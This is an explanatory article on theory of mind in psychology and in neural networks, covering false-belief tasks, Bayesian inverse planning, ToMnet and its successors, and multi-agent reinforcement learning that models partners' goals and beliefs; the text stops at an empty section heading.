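# Theory of mind in neural networks: how it is learned and how to tell what has been learned

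## What it means for a network to have a theory of mind

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. In an everyday example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker who sees a woman searching through her purse supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Psychologists have studied this capacity in children and apes since the late 1970s. Computer scientists have more recently looked for it in artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples or by trial and error. Some of these networks learn to predict where another agent will go next. Large language models, which learn to continue text, can often say what a character in a story wrongly believes. These successes are hard to interpret because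 training usually rewards the right answer however the network reaches it, and there may be several ways to reach it.

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on chimpanzees, defining it as ascribing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. The name is contentious because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, it seems to presuppose that people understand one another by applying a kind of folk science of the mind, when they may instead use their own mind as a working model of the other person's (a view known as simulation theory). Researchers who study neural networks generally use the term for the capacity to ascribe mental states, without assuming what produces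 it.

The evidence in the 1978 paper came from Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff showed her short videotapes of a human actor trying to reach bananas, paused each tape near its end, and had her choose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came from a single problem. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the actor wanted, but conceded that this experiment could not rule out that Sarah had met similar problems herself and picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence.

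### The false-belief test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the paper pointed to a more general weakness in tests of this kind, which *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains with an example. Suppose A knows that there is chocolate in the basket, sees B searching for food, and expects B to look in the basket. The prediction is correct, but A needed no idea of what B believes, because the chocolate really is there. As long as B's beliefs are true, A can predict B's behaviour as well from facts about the world as from facts about B's mind. The two predictions differ when B is mistaken, so a better test asks A to predict what B will do based on a false belief.

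Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for children in 1983. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone moves it to another place, and the child has to point to where the character will look when they return. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, a page that reproduces their abstract, reports that none of the 3- to 4-year-olds, 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds answered correctly in both of two stories.

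Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the test in 1985 so that children with autism could take it, and their version, the Sally-Anne task, became the standard one. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers based on where the marble actually is says the box. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 85% of typically developing four-year-olds in that study passed, as did 86% of children with Down syndrome, compared with 20% of children with autism.

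A wrong answer on the false-belief task is hard to interpret, because the child also has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and grasp that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Bloom and German point to the "false photograph" task, in which an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the picture shows. This task involves no false beliefs, yet three-year-olds fail it too. Two-year-olds asking for help to reach a toy were more likely to name it and point to it if their parent had not seen where it went, which suggests some grasp of what the parent knew. Bloom and German concluded that a child can fail the false-belief task and still have a theory of mind, but they still regarded success as informative.

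Four- and five-year-olds who pass the false-belief test may be following a cruder rule instead of reasoning about beliefs. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues call this rule perceptual access reasoning in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*. Under the rule, someone who cannot see the object does not know where it is, and someone who does not know will get it wrong. With two locations, the rule correctly predicts that Sally will look in the basket. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that with a third location, children guessed at chance between the two empty ones.

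Dennett had wanted a different sort of test, in which experimenters would look for spontaneous reactions such as laughter. NeuroDiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, a podcast episode with Dennett as guest, traces the idea to a puppet show he saw in 1964. He thought answers to verbal questions would be impossible to interpret, but language models produce little besides such answers.

### Prediction, information and use

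The same doubt applies to machines. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, a 2022 review of work in psychology and AI, recommends tasks that could distinguish a machine with theory of mind from one that has only learned a target outcome. In one task it describes, a child names one of six targets and fires a toy gun at it, while the experimenter secretly controls where the shot lands. Even when the shot hits a different target, typically developing four-year-olds report the one they meant to hit. Intention and outcome can differ in this task, much as belief and fact differ in the Sally-Anne task.

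The statement that a network has a theory of mind may rest on any of three claims, which writers often conflate. For example, a language model might read the Sally-Anne story and answer "basket".

- **Prediction.** The network's output matches what the character will do. Anyone can check this from outside.
- **Information.** Something in the network's internal activity varies with what Sally believes, so that an analyst who saw only that activity could tell whether she thinks the marble is in the basket or in the box.
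- **Use.** The network's answer depends on that activity. If the analyst changes the part that stands for Sally's belief from "basket" to "box", the answer changes to match.

Correct prediction does not show that a network holds information about beliefs or uses it. A network that always names the first container in the story will pass the standard Sally-Anne task without representing any belief. Holding the information does not show that the network uses it, either. A network that has processed the whole story may have stored where Sally put the marble, when she went out and what Anne did next. An analyst can work out Sally's belief from those facts even if the network never does, or if it does but answers on some other basis.

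A network that uses a representation of another agent's mental state must contain information about that state, but its prediction may still be wrong. It might represent Sally's belief, rely on it, and still answer incorrectly because it misinterprets the question, as a three-year-old may. In the strict sense, a mental-state model is one or more internal variables that represent another agent's belief, desire or intention and that the network uses to make predictions or answer questions.

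### What is inside a network

A neural network receives its input, such as a picture of a maze or a paragraph of text, as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the results, called activations. Weights normally stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. A network uses the same weights for every version of the Sally-Anne story, so if it tracks what Sally believes in a particular version, that information must be in the activations.

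An embedding is a list of numbers that represents one item, such as a word or an agent. Training tends to give similar embeddings to items that the network should treat similarly. An observer network, which learns to predict another agent's behaviour from observing it, may summarise that agent in an agent embedding, as the 2018 system ToMnet does.

Training typically starts from random weights. The network produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired one. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

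new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats with fresh examples, often millions of times, and no one ever decides what a particular weight is for.

Most language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, and the layers read from it and add their results back into it. Much of the computation happens separately at each position, but attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the model has to complete the sentence "Sally will look for the marble in the", attention heads must carry information about the basket from much earlier in the story to the final position. The model then uses the last state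 of the stream to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read a given property, such as where Sally thinks the marble is, from a network's activations. This gives evidence about whether the activations contain that information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers can use activation patching, which replaces part of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another to see how the output changes.

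### Training that scores only the output

Black-box optimisation here means training that scores only a network's outputs, not how it computes them. Suppose an observer network correctly predicts that an agent in a maze will turn left. It gets the same score whether it has inferred that the agent wants the blue square or has learned that agents near that wall turn left. If both methods fit all the training cases equally well, the score does not favour the one that infers the agent's desire.

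The term "black-box" also has an older, separate meaning. Engineers and mathematicians often use it for derivative-free optimisation, in which the optimiser can evaluate a function at chosen inputs but has no access to its gradients. Tuning a machine by running it at different settings is an example. Gradient descent is not derivative-free, since it uses the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. It can still be black-box training in the sense above, because the loss depends only on the network's output.

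### The hand-built alternative

A designer can also write concepts of belief and desire directly into a program that reasons about them. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) did this in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* with a model called Bayesian theory of mind, which they built to explain how people interpret the behaviour of others.

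Their running example is a hungry student on a campus where three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, share two parking spots. From the office door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch an animation of this judge that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably round the corner, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

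The program reaches that judgement by running a model of the student in reverse. The forward model has three parts. The student perceives whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally on what he sees, and plans efficient actions to get what he wants given those beliefs. For a single action, Bayes' rule then gives

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

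Here A is the action, D the student's desires, P what he perceives and S the actual situation. B is his beliefs, both before (B₀) and after (B₁) he looks. From right to left, the factors represent the observer's prior assumptions, perception, belief updating and planning. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Invented numbers show how the inversion works. Suppose Korean food is worth 40 points to the student, Mexican food is worth 80, and each step subtracts 1. Going straight to the Korean truck takes 5 steps and leaves him with 35 points. Going round the building takes 15 steps and leaves him with 65 if the Mexican truck is there. If it isn't, he has to come back to the Korean truck, which takes 25 steps in total and leaves him with 15. A hopeful student, who thinks the Mexican truck has an even chance of being there, expects 40 points from the detour, so he should take it. A doubtful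 student, who gives it one chance in ten, expects only 20, so he should go straight to the Korean truck.

People do not always choose the better option, so the model has the agent pick each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a higher β makes worse choices rarer. With β at 0.1, the hopeful student takes the detour 62% of the time and the doubtful one 18%. An observer who thought the two equally likely before seeing the detour should then put the chance that the student is hopeful at 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.18), or about 77%. The choice depends on the desire as much as the belief. If Mexican food had been worth only 60, an even chance would not have justified the walk, so the program has to infer belief and desire together.

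Baker and colleagues tested the full model against three simpler ones. The first assumed that the agent always knows where everything is, and the second that walking takes no effort. The third left out mental states and mapped features of the agent's motion, such as movement towards a truck, directly to ratings of belief and desire. The full model closely matched people's judgements, and the comparison showed that each of its parts contributed to the fit. This is good evidence about the pattern of human judgements, though a brain could produce the same pattern by some other calculation.

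In this program the claim about use holds by construction, because the program cannot interpret the student's path without going through B and D. Anyone can print their values at any step, because the designer defined and named them. But the designer also has to list the possibilities in advance. An earlier version, in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), allowed seven levels of desire for each truck, which makes 343 combinations for three trucks and would make more than 280 million for ten.

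Some later work keeps the hand-built core and uses a neural network for a narrower task. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), a language model translates English statements about what an agent believes into logical formulas, and a Bayesian program of the same family uses the agent's actions to calculate how probable each formula is. The inferred beliefs are represented in the Bayesian program, where a person can read them.

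## Training a network to predict other agents

Baker and colleagues' program can interpret the hungry student's walk because its designers specified how a student perceives, updates beliefs and plans. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to train a neural network to learn this from examples instead. Their observer network, ToMnet, receives recordings of simulated agents moving around small mazes and learns to predict what they will do next. It has no built-in notion of a goal or a belief. Many later observer networks borrow its design.

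### The task

Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted an observer network that could make sensible predictions about an unfamiliar agent after a few episodes, where an episode is one run through one maze. A network trained on thousands of moves by a single agent would store that agent's habits in its weights and would need retraining for each new agent. The researchers therefore treated the problem as meta-learning, in which a network learns how to learn from small amounts of new data.

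Each training example involves one agent from a large population. ToMnet receives some of the agent's past episodes, but no label identifying the agent. The same agent then starts in a new maze, and ToMnet predicts what it will do there, sometimes after receiving the first part of that episode. The loss compares the prediction with what the agent did. Because the next example involves a different agent, memorising one agent's habits is of little use. The weights have to capture what the agents have in common and a method for working out from past episodes how each one differs. After training, ToMnet's weights are fixed, and it adapts to a new agent only through its activations.

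The formal set-up separates the maze from the agent. A maze is M = (S, A, T), where S is the set of possible states, A the available actions and T the rules by which actions change the state. An agent is a list of five things, (Ω, ω, R, γ, π):

- Ω is the set of observations it can receive, and ω determines which of them it receives in a given state.
- R is its reward for each outcome, and γ is how much it discounts later rewards.
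- π is its policy, which gives the probability of each action.

Two agents in the same maze can seek different objects and see different amounts of their surroundings. ToMnet receives the full state of the maze and every action the agent takes, but must infer anything it needs about the agent's rewards, policy or field of view.

### The three modules

ToMnet has three modules, which train together. The character net processes the agent's past episodes, turning each one into a short list of numbers and adding the lists up:

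e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τ_N)

Here τ₁ to τ_N are the past episodes, each a sequence of maze states and actions, and f is a neural network. The sum, e_char, is the character embedding, which ToMnet uses as its agent embedding. It was two or eight numbers long in these experiments and is all zeros when there are no past episodes.

The mental state net processes the current episode up to the step before the prediction:

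e_mental = g(τ_current up to step t − 1, e_char)

This second network, g, also takes the character embedding as input, since the same detour may mean different things in different agents. Its output keeps the layout of the maze, with 32 numbers for each of the 121 squares.

The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the maze, x_t, and outputs a probability for each possible next action a:

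π̂(a | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

In most of the experiments, ToMnet also predicts which objects the agent will have picked up by the end of the episode, as well as the agent's successor representation. This is a map of the squares the agent will occupy from now on, in which later visits count for less. ToMnet predicts three such maps, with discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.5, a visit three steps from now has an eighth of the weight of a visit now, while at 0.99 it has 97%, so the maps range from the agent's immediate surroundings to its whole route.

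The loss for the next action is −log π̂(a), where a is the action the agent took. The loss is 0.69 if ToMnet gave that action a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1. The other predictions have similar losses, and training gives them all equal weight.

Rabinowitz and colleagues call the learned weights a "general theory of mind" and the embedding of one agent an "agent-specific theory of mind". In statistical terms, the weights hold the prior, meaning what to expect of an agent before seeing it act, and the embedding helps turn this into a posterior, meaning what to expect given its behaviour so far. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) similarly defines the general problem as learning a mapping from agents and their environments to models.

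The modules are named for what their designers wanted them to do. The training is black-box, so the mental state net need not represent a belief or any other mental state.

### Agents that act at random

The first experiment used agents with no goals. Each one chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with its own fixed probabilities, wherever it was in the maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter, α, controls how uneven they are. A typical agent takes the same action nearly every time when α = 0.01, but agents spread their choices much more evenly when α = 3.

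A separate ToMnet was trained for each value of α, using 1,000 agents. The network received zero to ten past observations of an agent, each a single action in a single maze, and had to predict the agent's first action in a new maze. The mental state net was left out because there was no current episode to process.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction for this problem. If the agent has taken an action n times in N observations, then

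Pr(it takes that action next) = (n + α) / (N + 5α)

With no observations, the probability of each action is 1/5 for any α. After the agent has moved left once, the probability that it will move left again is (1 + α) / (1 + 5α), which is 0.96 for α = 0.01 and 0.25 for α = 3. One observation is therefore nearly enough to predict the next move in a population whose agents tend to repeat one action, but it changes the prediction little in a more erratic population. After five moves to the left in a row, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.40, respectively.

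ToMnet's predictions matched this curve, although its designers had not given it the formula or the value of α. A ToMnet trained on one kind of agent predicted other kinds less accurately, as expected if its weights encoded a prior that was wrong for them.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet on a mixture of the two kinds. The best prediction then depends on both the agent's kind and its past moves. Suppose that half the agents are of each kind. A first move to the left is equally likely from both, so it gives no evidence of the agent's kind. The chance of a second move to the left is the average of 0.96 for a creature of habit and 0.25 for the other kind, or about 0.61. If the agent goes left again, the probability that it is a creature of habit rises from 50% to 79%. If it does something else, the probability falls to 5%. ToMnet learned to make this two-level inference too.

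This result did not surprise Rabinowitz and colleagues, because earlier work on meta-learning had suggested that networks trained this way would approximate Bayesian inference. They presented it as showing that reasoning about other agents begins as an inference problem. The experiment also shows that a network can predict these agents without a theory of mind, since they have no beliefs or desires to represent and a count of their past actions is enough. When the embedding had only two numbers, agents were grouped by the action they had taken most often.

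### Agents with goals

The next agents had preferences among four coloured objects, placed in 11×11 mazes with a few random walls. Picking up any object ended the episode and earned the agent a reward between 0 and 1, and for each agent one object carried nearly all of the reward. The agent lost 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for each collision with a wall. The agents could see the whole maze and found the best route with value iteration, a standard planning algorithm.

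ToMnet first received one complete past episode and the starting position in a new maze. Its predictions of the agent's next move, final object and route were qualitatively similar to what the agent did. In a harder version, it received only isolated moves, one from each of up to ten past episodes. Its predictions improved with more of these moves, but they beat chance even with none, because all such agents share some behaviour, such as moving out of corners. If walls shut an agent in with a blue object, ToMnet predicted that it would take the object whatever it had preferred in the past, since taking it ends the episode and stops penalties from accumulating.

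When ToMnet represented each agent with a two-number embedding, agents that preferred the same object ended up close together. This happened even when ToMnet had to predict only the next action, because an agent's preferences were useful for predicting its moves. In this simple case, an analyst could tell from the embedding which object an agent preferred.

Preference and effort can be hard to tell apart, as with the student who walks past one food truck to look for another. To test this, Rabinowitz and colleagues raised the penalty for each move from 0.01 to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. An ordinary agent that walks ten squares to an object worth 1 ends up with 0.9, but a high-penalty agent would end up with −4, so it generally heads for the nearest object. ToMnet learned to tell the two types apart after seeing one episode. If an agent had gone a long way for the orange object, ToMnet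 predicted that it would choose orange again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken a green object that was also the closest, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object next time, whatever the colour. Baker and colleagues had built the trade-off between preference and effort into their program by hand.

### Agents that are themselves neural networks

Planning algorithms are tidy subjects, since they always take the best route. Rabinowitz and colleagues next trained neural networks to act in the mazes by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect rewards. These agents earned the most by first reaching a subgoal, marked with a star, and then picking up their preferred object. There were three species:

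- Blind agents received no view of the maze, only their own last action and reward, but had a memory.
- Sighted agents without memory saw the 5×5 block of squares around them and reacted to whatever was in it.
- Sighted agents with memory saw the same block and could also use what they had seen earlier.

ToMnet was trained on 120 neural network agents, ten for each combination of three species and four preferred objects. It was tested on another 120, trained from different random starting points. For each agent, ToMnet received four past episodes and the current episode up to a random moment. The input did not include the agent's species.

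ToMnet learned to predict that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall and then turn, that sighted agents without memory would pick up objects as they came across them, and that those with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal. However, it was tested only on new individuals from the species it was trained on, not on new species.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then removed or scrambled parts of ToMnet to see what each contributed. These are the losses on held-out agents, where lower is better:

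| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects picked up |
|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Mental-state embedding only | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Character embedding only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Both embeddings | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 |
| Both, mental-state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 |

ToMnet typically gave the agent's actual next action a probability of about 33% without either embedding and about 48% with both. The character embedding accounted for nearly all of the improvement in predicting which object the agent would eventually take, which makes sense because an agent's preference never changes.

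In the last two rows, each agent's embedding was replaced with another agent's from the same batch. With the wrong character embedding, the loss for the next action was 1.69, worse than the 1.61 that ToMnet would have scored by giving all five actions equal probability. ToMnet's predictions therefore depend on the embeddings. But swapping embeddings changes everything that distinguishes one agent from another, including species, preference and habits, so it does not show that any part of the embedding stands for a desire or a belief.

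### A Sally-Anne test in a maze

An agent that sees only part of the maze can be wrong about the rest, which made a false-belief test possible. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the other four objects would instantly swap places. An agent with a 5×5 view sees two squares in each direction, so if the swap happened entirely outside this range, the agent's next move was the same as if nothing had changed, just as Sally goes back to the basket.

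Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 sighted agents with memory and tested it on 40 others. They built a scenario in which an agent passes its preferred blue object, goes on to the subgoal, and would then normally turn back to the left to collect the object. In some runs a swap moved the object in the meantime. They varied the distance to the subgoal, so that the agent could see the swap in some versions and not in others, and measured how much the swap reduced the probability of turning back:

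reduction = (Pr(left | no swap) − Pr(left | swap)) / Pr(left | no swap)

For example, if a swap lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the reduction would be 75%. For the real agents, the reduction was large when the swap was in view and absent when it was not.

ToMnet had to predict this while receiving the state of the whole maze, including swaps that the agent could not see. If it had predicted that each agent would go to the blue object's real location, it would have failed, like a child who says that Sally will look in the box. Instead it predicted that agents would turn back after a swap they had not seen. The test measured only predictions of behaviour and did not require ToMnet to report where the agent believed the object was. Experiments that track where infants and apes look in anticipation of someone's next move also measure only expected behaviour.

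One hand-built scenario could be a special case, so Rabinowitz and colleagues repeated the comparison in randomly generated mazes. They let each agent reach the subgoal, kept the episodes in which it had seen its preferred object on the way, and compared its behaviour with and without a swap. The agents often reacted to swaps within two squares but not to more distant ones. ToMnet's predictions followed the same trend, except that it expected even swaps well out of view to have some effect. It also correctly predicted that agents would correct their course later, once they had had time to discover the swap.

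In a further version, the agents had fields of view ranging from 3×3 to 9×9, and ToMnet had to infer from past behaviour how far each could see. It predicted that agents with wider views would respond to more distant swaps. (Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict what agents would report about the locations of objects, using the agents' own reports as labels.)

Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised by the results from a ToMnet that had never encountered a swap in training. Its predictions on the random mazes showed qualitatively the same pattern, though it had no examples from which to memorise how agents behave after an unseen swap. They concluded that a network can learn from watching competent agents with limited views that agents act according to their own picture of the world, which may be mistaken. The soft boundary is also consistent with ToMnet having learned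 only that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next step.

### What the design leaves open

Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments were limited to small grids. ToMnet also always had a complete view of the maze, whereas people often have to work out what someone else knows that they themselves don't. Finally, ToMnet only made predictions, and they thought an important next step would be to put it inside an agent that has to act among others.

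ToMnet also needed a great deal of data. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who pointed out that it took 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. He calculated that a baby learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

Nothing in the design is specific to minds. In *Theory of Machine Networks*, Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018) used a simplified version of it to model cars in a racing simulator. Their network received a sequence of throttle, brake and steering inputs and the resulting movements, summarised the car in an embedding, and predicted its response to the next input. They trained it on 42 cars and tested it on 12 others. The mean squared error was 0.004 on the training cars and 0.008 on the new ones, which is small for values that ranged up to about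 60. SUVs had similar embeddings, probably because they are heavy. All the cars drove the same track, so the test was not very demanding, but it shows that a network of this type can summarise an unfamiliar system that has no beliefs or desires and predict its behaviour. Good predictions from an agent embedding are therefore weak evidence that the embedding represents a mind.

### Later observer networks

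*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) later adapted ToMnet to richer scenes, using 3D animations in which an agent jumps over walls or crosses bridges to reach an object. The network had to judge how surprising the agent's behaviour was, as in experiments with infants. It did reasonably well on scenes like those it was trained on, but much worse when the physical set-up changed.

In *ToMCAT*, Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025) took up two of the limits that Rabinowitz and colleagues had named. Their observer is a member of a team and has only a partial view. They used a version of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players put onions in pots and serve the soup. They trained seven kinds of agent, each with its own set of rewards, including a cook, a server and one that just follows its partner. The observer network receives its own role as an extra input, because a partner's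 behaviour depends on who it is working with. A second network uses the observer network's embeddings to generate a plan for both players. The agent follows this plan until events diverge too far from it, then makes a new one.

Each soup was worth 20 points. With four past episodes of its partner, the agent averaged 23.5 points a game, compared with 14.2 for a similar planner that had no embeddings and was guided only by its own role. Pairs of agents that had trained together averaged 42.0. Without past episodes, the agent had to form its embeddings of the partner during the game, and its average fell to 12.5, no better than the planner without embeddings. Sequeira and colleagues think this was partly because they had always supplied four past episodes in training.

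*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also uses Overcooked, but trains its observer on labelled intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile. The game supplies the labels. Training on labelled intentions makes the network's output easy to read, but the designer has to write a fixed list of them in advance.

Labels for beliefs are harder to get, because outside a simulation an observer cannot look up what another agent believes. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the observer get them from itself. In the paper's model, an agent searches a maze for a target and keeps an explicit estimate of where the target might be. It uses records of its own behaviour and beliefs to train a network that predicts what other agents are looking for. Compared with a network trained without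 belief labels, the largest overall gain in accuracy was about 1.9 percentage points (69.5% against 67.6%, where chance is 25%). The gain reached 7 points when the other agent could not yet see its target and had to rely on its beliefs.

The benefit was greatest with moderate amounts of training data and faded with more. The network does not use its belief prediction as an input when it predicts the target. Bianco and colleagues suggest that learning both tasks at once mainly kept the network from memorising its training examples.

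Two systems from 2026 scale up the setting and use modules named after beliefs, desires and intentions. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 pedestrians on a map of a real campus with 3,185 locations and had networks predict where each was going. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). After a quarter of the route, ToMnet scored 0.86 and HiVAE 0.10. A predictor that was always certain and right 95% of the time would also score 0.10. HiVAE's score stayed at about 0.10 until near the end of the route, which is odd because a network that infers destinations from movement should improve as it receives more of the movement. The names also don't show what the modules have learned, and the researchers acknowledge that nothing ties the learned variables to actual mental states.

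The same group later addressed that problem in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), which simulates pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations and may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network is trained on correct answers from the simulator to estimate, from a pedestrian's earlier trips, how much they like each place and whether they believe it is open. The module that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and a summary of the current path. Earlier trips can therefore affect the prediction only through variables labelled as desires and beliefs, and a researcher can edit either to see how the prediction changes.

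Given half of a route, the network picked the right destination 36% of the time, both for familiar pedestrians and for new ones. Given the complete route, it was right 56% of the time for familiar pedestrians and 57% for new ones, even though the route ends at the destination. Doering and colleagues attribute this to the network averaging over all the steps, which gives the last one too little weight. A hand-built Bayesian model that assumed pedestrians take short routes was about as accurate at the halfway point and reached 93% with the complete route.

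The desire variable worked roughly as intended. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a liking for one category of destination, such as food outlets, raised that category's predicted probability by 13 to 34 percentage points on average. The belief variable worked much less well. The network was poor at identifying which places a pedestrian believed to be closed, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 33%. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only about 2 points. When the researchers removed the belief module, accuracy changed by less than 1 point. They take this as a sign that an editable belief variable can be included with little loss of accuracy, but it also means that the variable contributes almost nothing to the network's predictive accuracy.

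## Models of others learned as a by-product of reward or text

ToMnet and its successors learn about other agents because they are trained to predict what those agents will do. Many other networks interact with agents, or process stories about people, without being trained specifically to make such predictions. Reinforcement learning trains a network only to collect reward, and a language model is trained only to predict the next token. Either kind of network may come to track what someone else wants or believes, but only if this improves its reward or its predictions.

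### When modelling a partner pays

Suppose two agents earn a point each if they go through different doors, A and B, and the partner's movements give away which door it is heading for. If the partner picks each door half the time, an agent that ignores it and always takes B earns 0.5 points on average, while an agent that works out the partner's choice earns 1. If the partner picks A 99% of the time, always taking B earns 0.99, so working out the partner's choice adds only 0.01. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information:

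value of knowing z = E[max_a R(a, z)] − max_a E[R(a, z)]

Here z is whatever is hidden about the partner (such as its goal), a is the agent's action, R is the reward, and E is the average over the partners the agent meets. If the same action is best with every partner, the value is zero and reward creates no pressure to model the partner, even if its movements reveal a lot about z.

*What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) suggests that competition for food could create this pressure. It draws on experiments from the early 2000s in which a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee faced each other across a space with food and two walls. The dominant animal nearly always takes food that both can see, but the subordinate got more when a wall hid one piece from its rival. The paper describes a version with two artificial agents.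 The subordinate agent mostly learned to go for food that the dominant one could not see and to avoid food that it could, though it still made mistakes. This is evidence only about behaviour, because a rule about walls and the direction the other agent is facing would produce the same choices.

### Building the model in

A designer can instead give the agent a place to store the other's goal and a procedure for filling it in. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called Self Other-Modeling. Their agents see the whole board but not each other's goals. Each agent has one network, f, with weights θ, and uses it in two ways:

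own next action: f(s_self, z_self, z_other; θ)

other's next action: f(s_other, z_other, z_self; θ)

Here s is the state of the game from the position of whoever is about to act, z_self is the agent's own goal, and z_other is its current guess at the other's goal. The second line uses the same weights as the first but swaps the two players. After the other player moves, the agent calculates the probability its own network gives that move under the current guess. It then adjusts the guess, not the weights, by gradient descent to make the move more probable. It makes ten adjustments per step and chooses its own action using the new guess. The weights change only at the end of the game, in response to reward. This resembles simulation theory, since the agent in effect looks for the goal that would have made it act as the other player did.

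In one of the test games, two agents collect coins of three colours. Each has a secret colour, and both receive the same reward:

R = (coins in agent 1's colour)² + (coins in agent 2's colour)² − (coins in the third colour)²

An agent that does not know its partner's colour cannot tell which of the other two colours of coin is helpful and which is harmful. Self Other-Modeling agents collected significantly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third. Raileanu and colleagues compared them with agents that were also trained to predict their partner's next move. Those agents predicted about half the moves correctly but collected as many harmful coins as helpful ones, so they had learned to predict behaviour without learning to use the goal behind it.

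Across three games, the Self Other-Modeling agent correctly inferred the other player's goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes. It won 75% to 80% of matches against the comparison agents in a competitive game, but its advantage was small in a game where it needed longer to infer the goal. The method assumes that the other player would act as the agent would, and the designer must list the possible goals in advance.

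Some games also require beliefs about beliefs. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defined these step by step:

B⁰(i) = p(S | H(i))

Bˡ(i) = p(Bˡ⁻¹(j) | H(i)) for l ≥ 1

H(i) is everything agent i has observed and done so far, and S is the hidden state of the game. The zeroth-order belief B⁰ is about the game itself, the first-order belief B¹ is about another player's zeroth-order belief, and so on. A separate loss trains the part of the network that holds these beliefs, using the true state and the other players' histories, which can be revealed once a game is over.

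Moreno and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Each time the first player listens, there is a 50% chance of a growl that reveals the tiger's door. The second player hears whether there was a growl, but not where it came from, and has to guess whether the first player will open a door or listen again. To do this, it needs to know whether the first player knows where the tiger is.

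The second player learns from samples of the first player's belief, each either "left" or "right". A single sample is "left" half the time whether or not the tiger growled, so it can't show whether there was a growl. Ten samples all agree after a growl, but after silence the chance that all ten are "left" is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Agents trained on ten samples solved the game, and agents trained on one failed badly.

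In a larger game based on rock-paper-scissors, agents with these beliefs earned more than agents of the same size without them. They also beat agents trained to predict the opponent's actions and observations. First-order beliefs gave a further advantage, but again only with ten samples. The drawback is that the designer has to choose what the beliefs are about and supply information that players would not normally have.

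### Three agents and three landmarks

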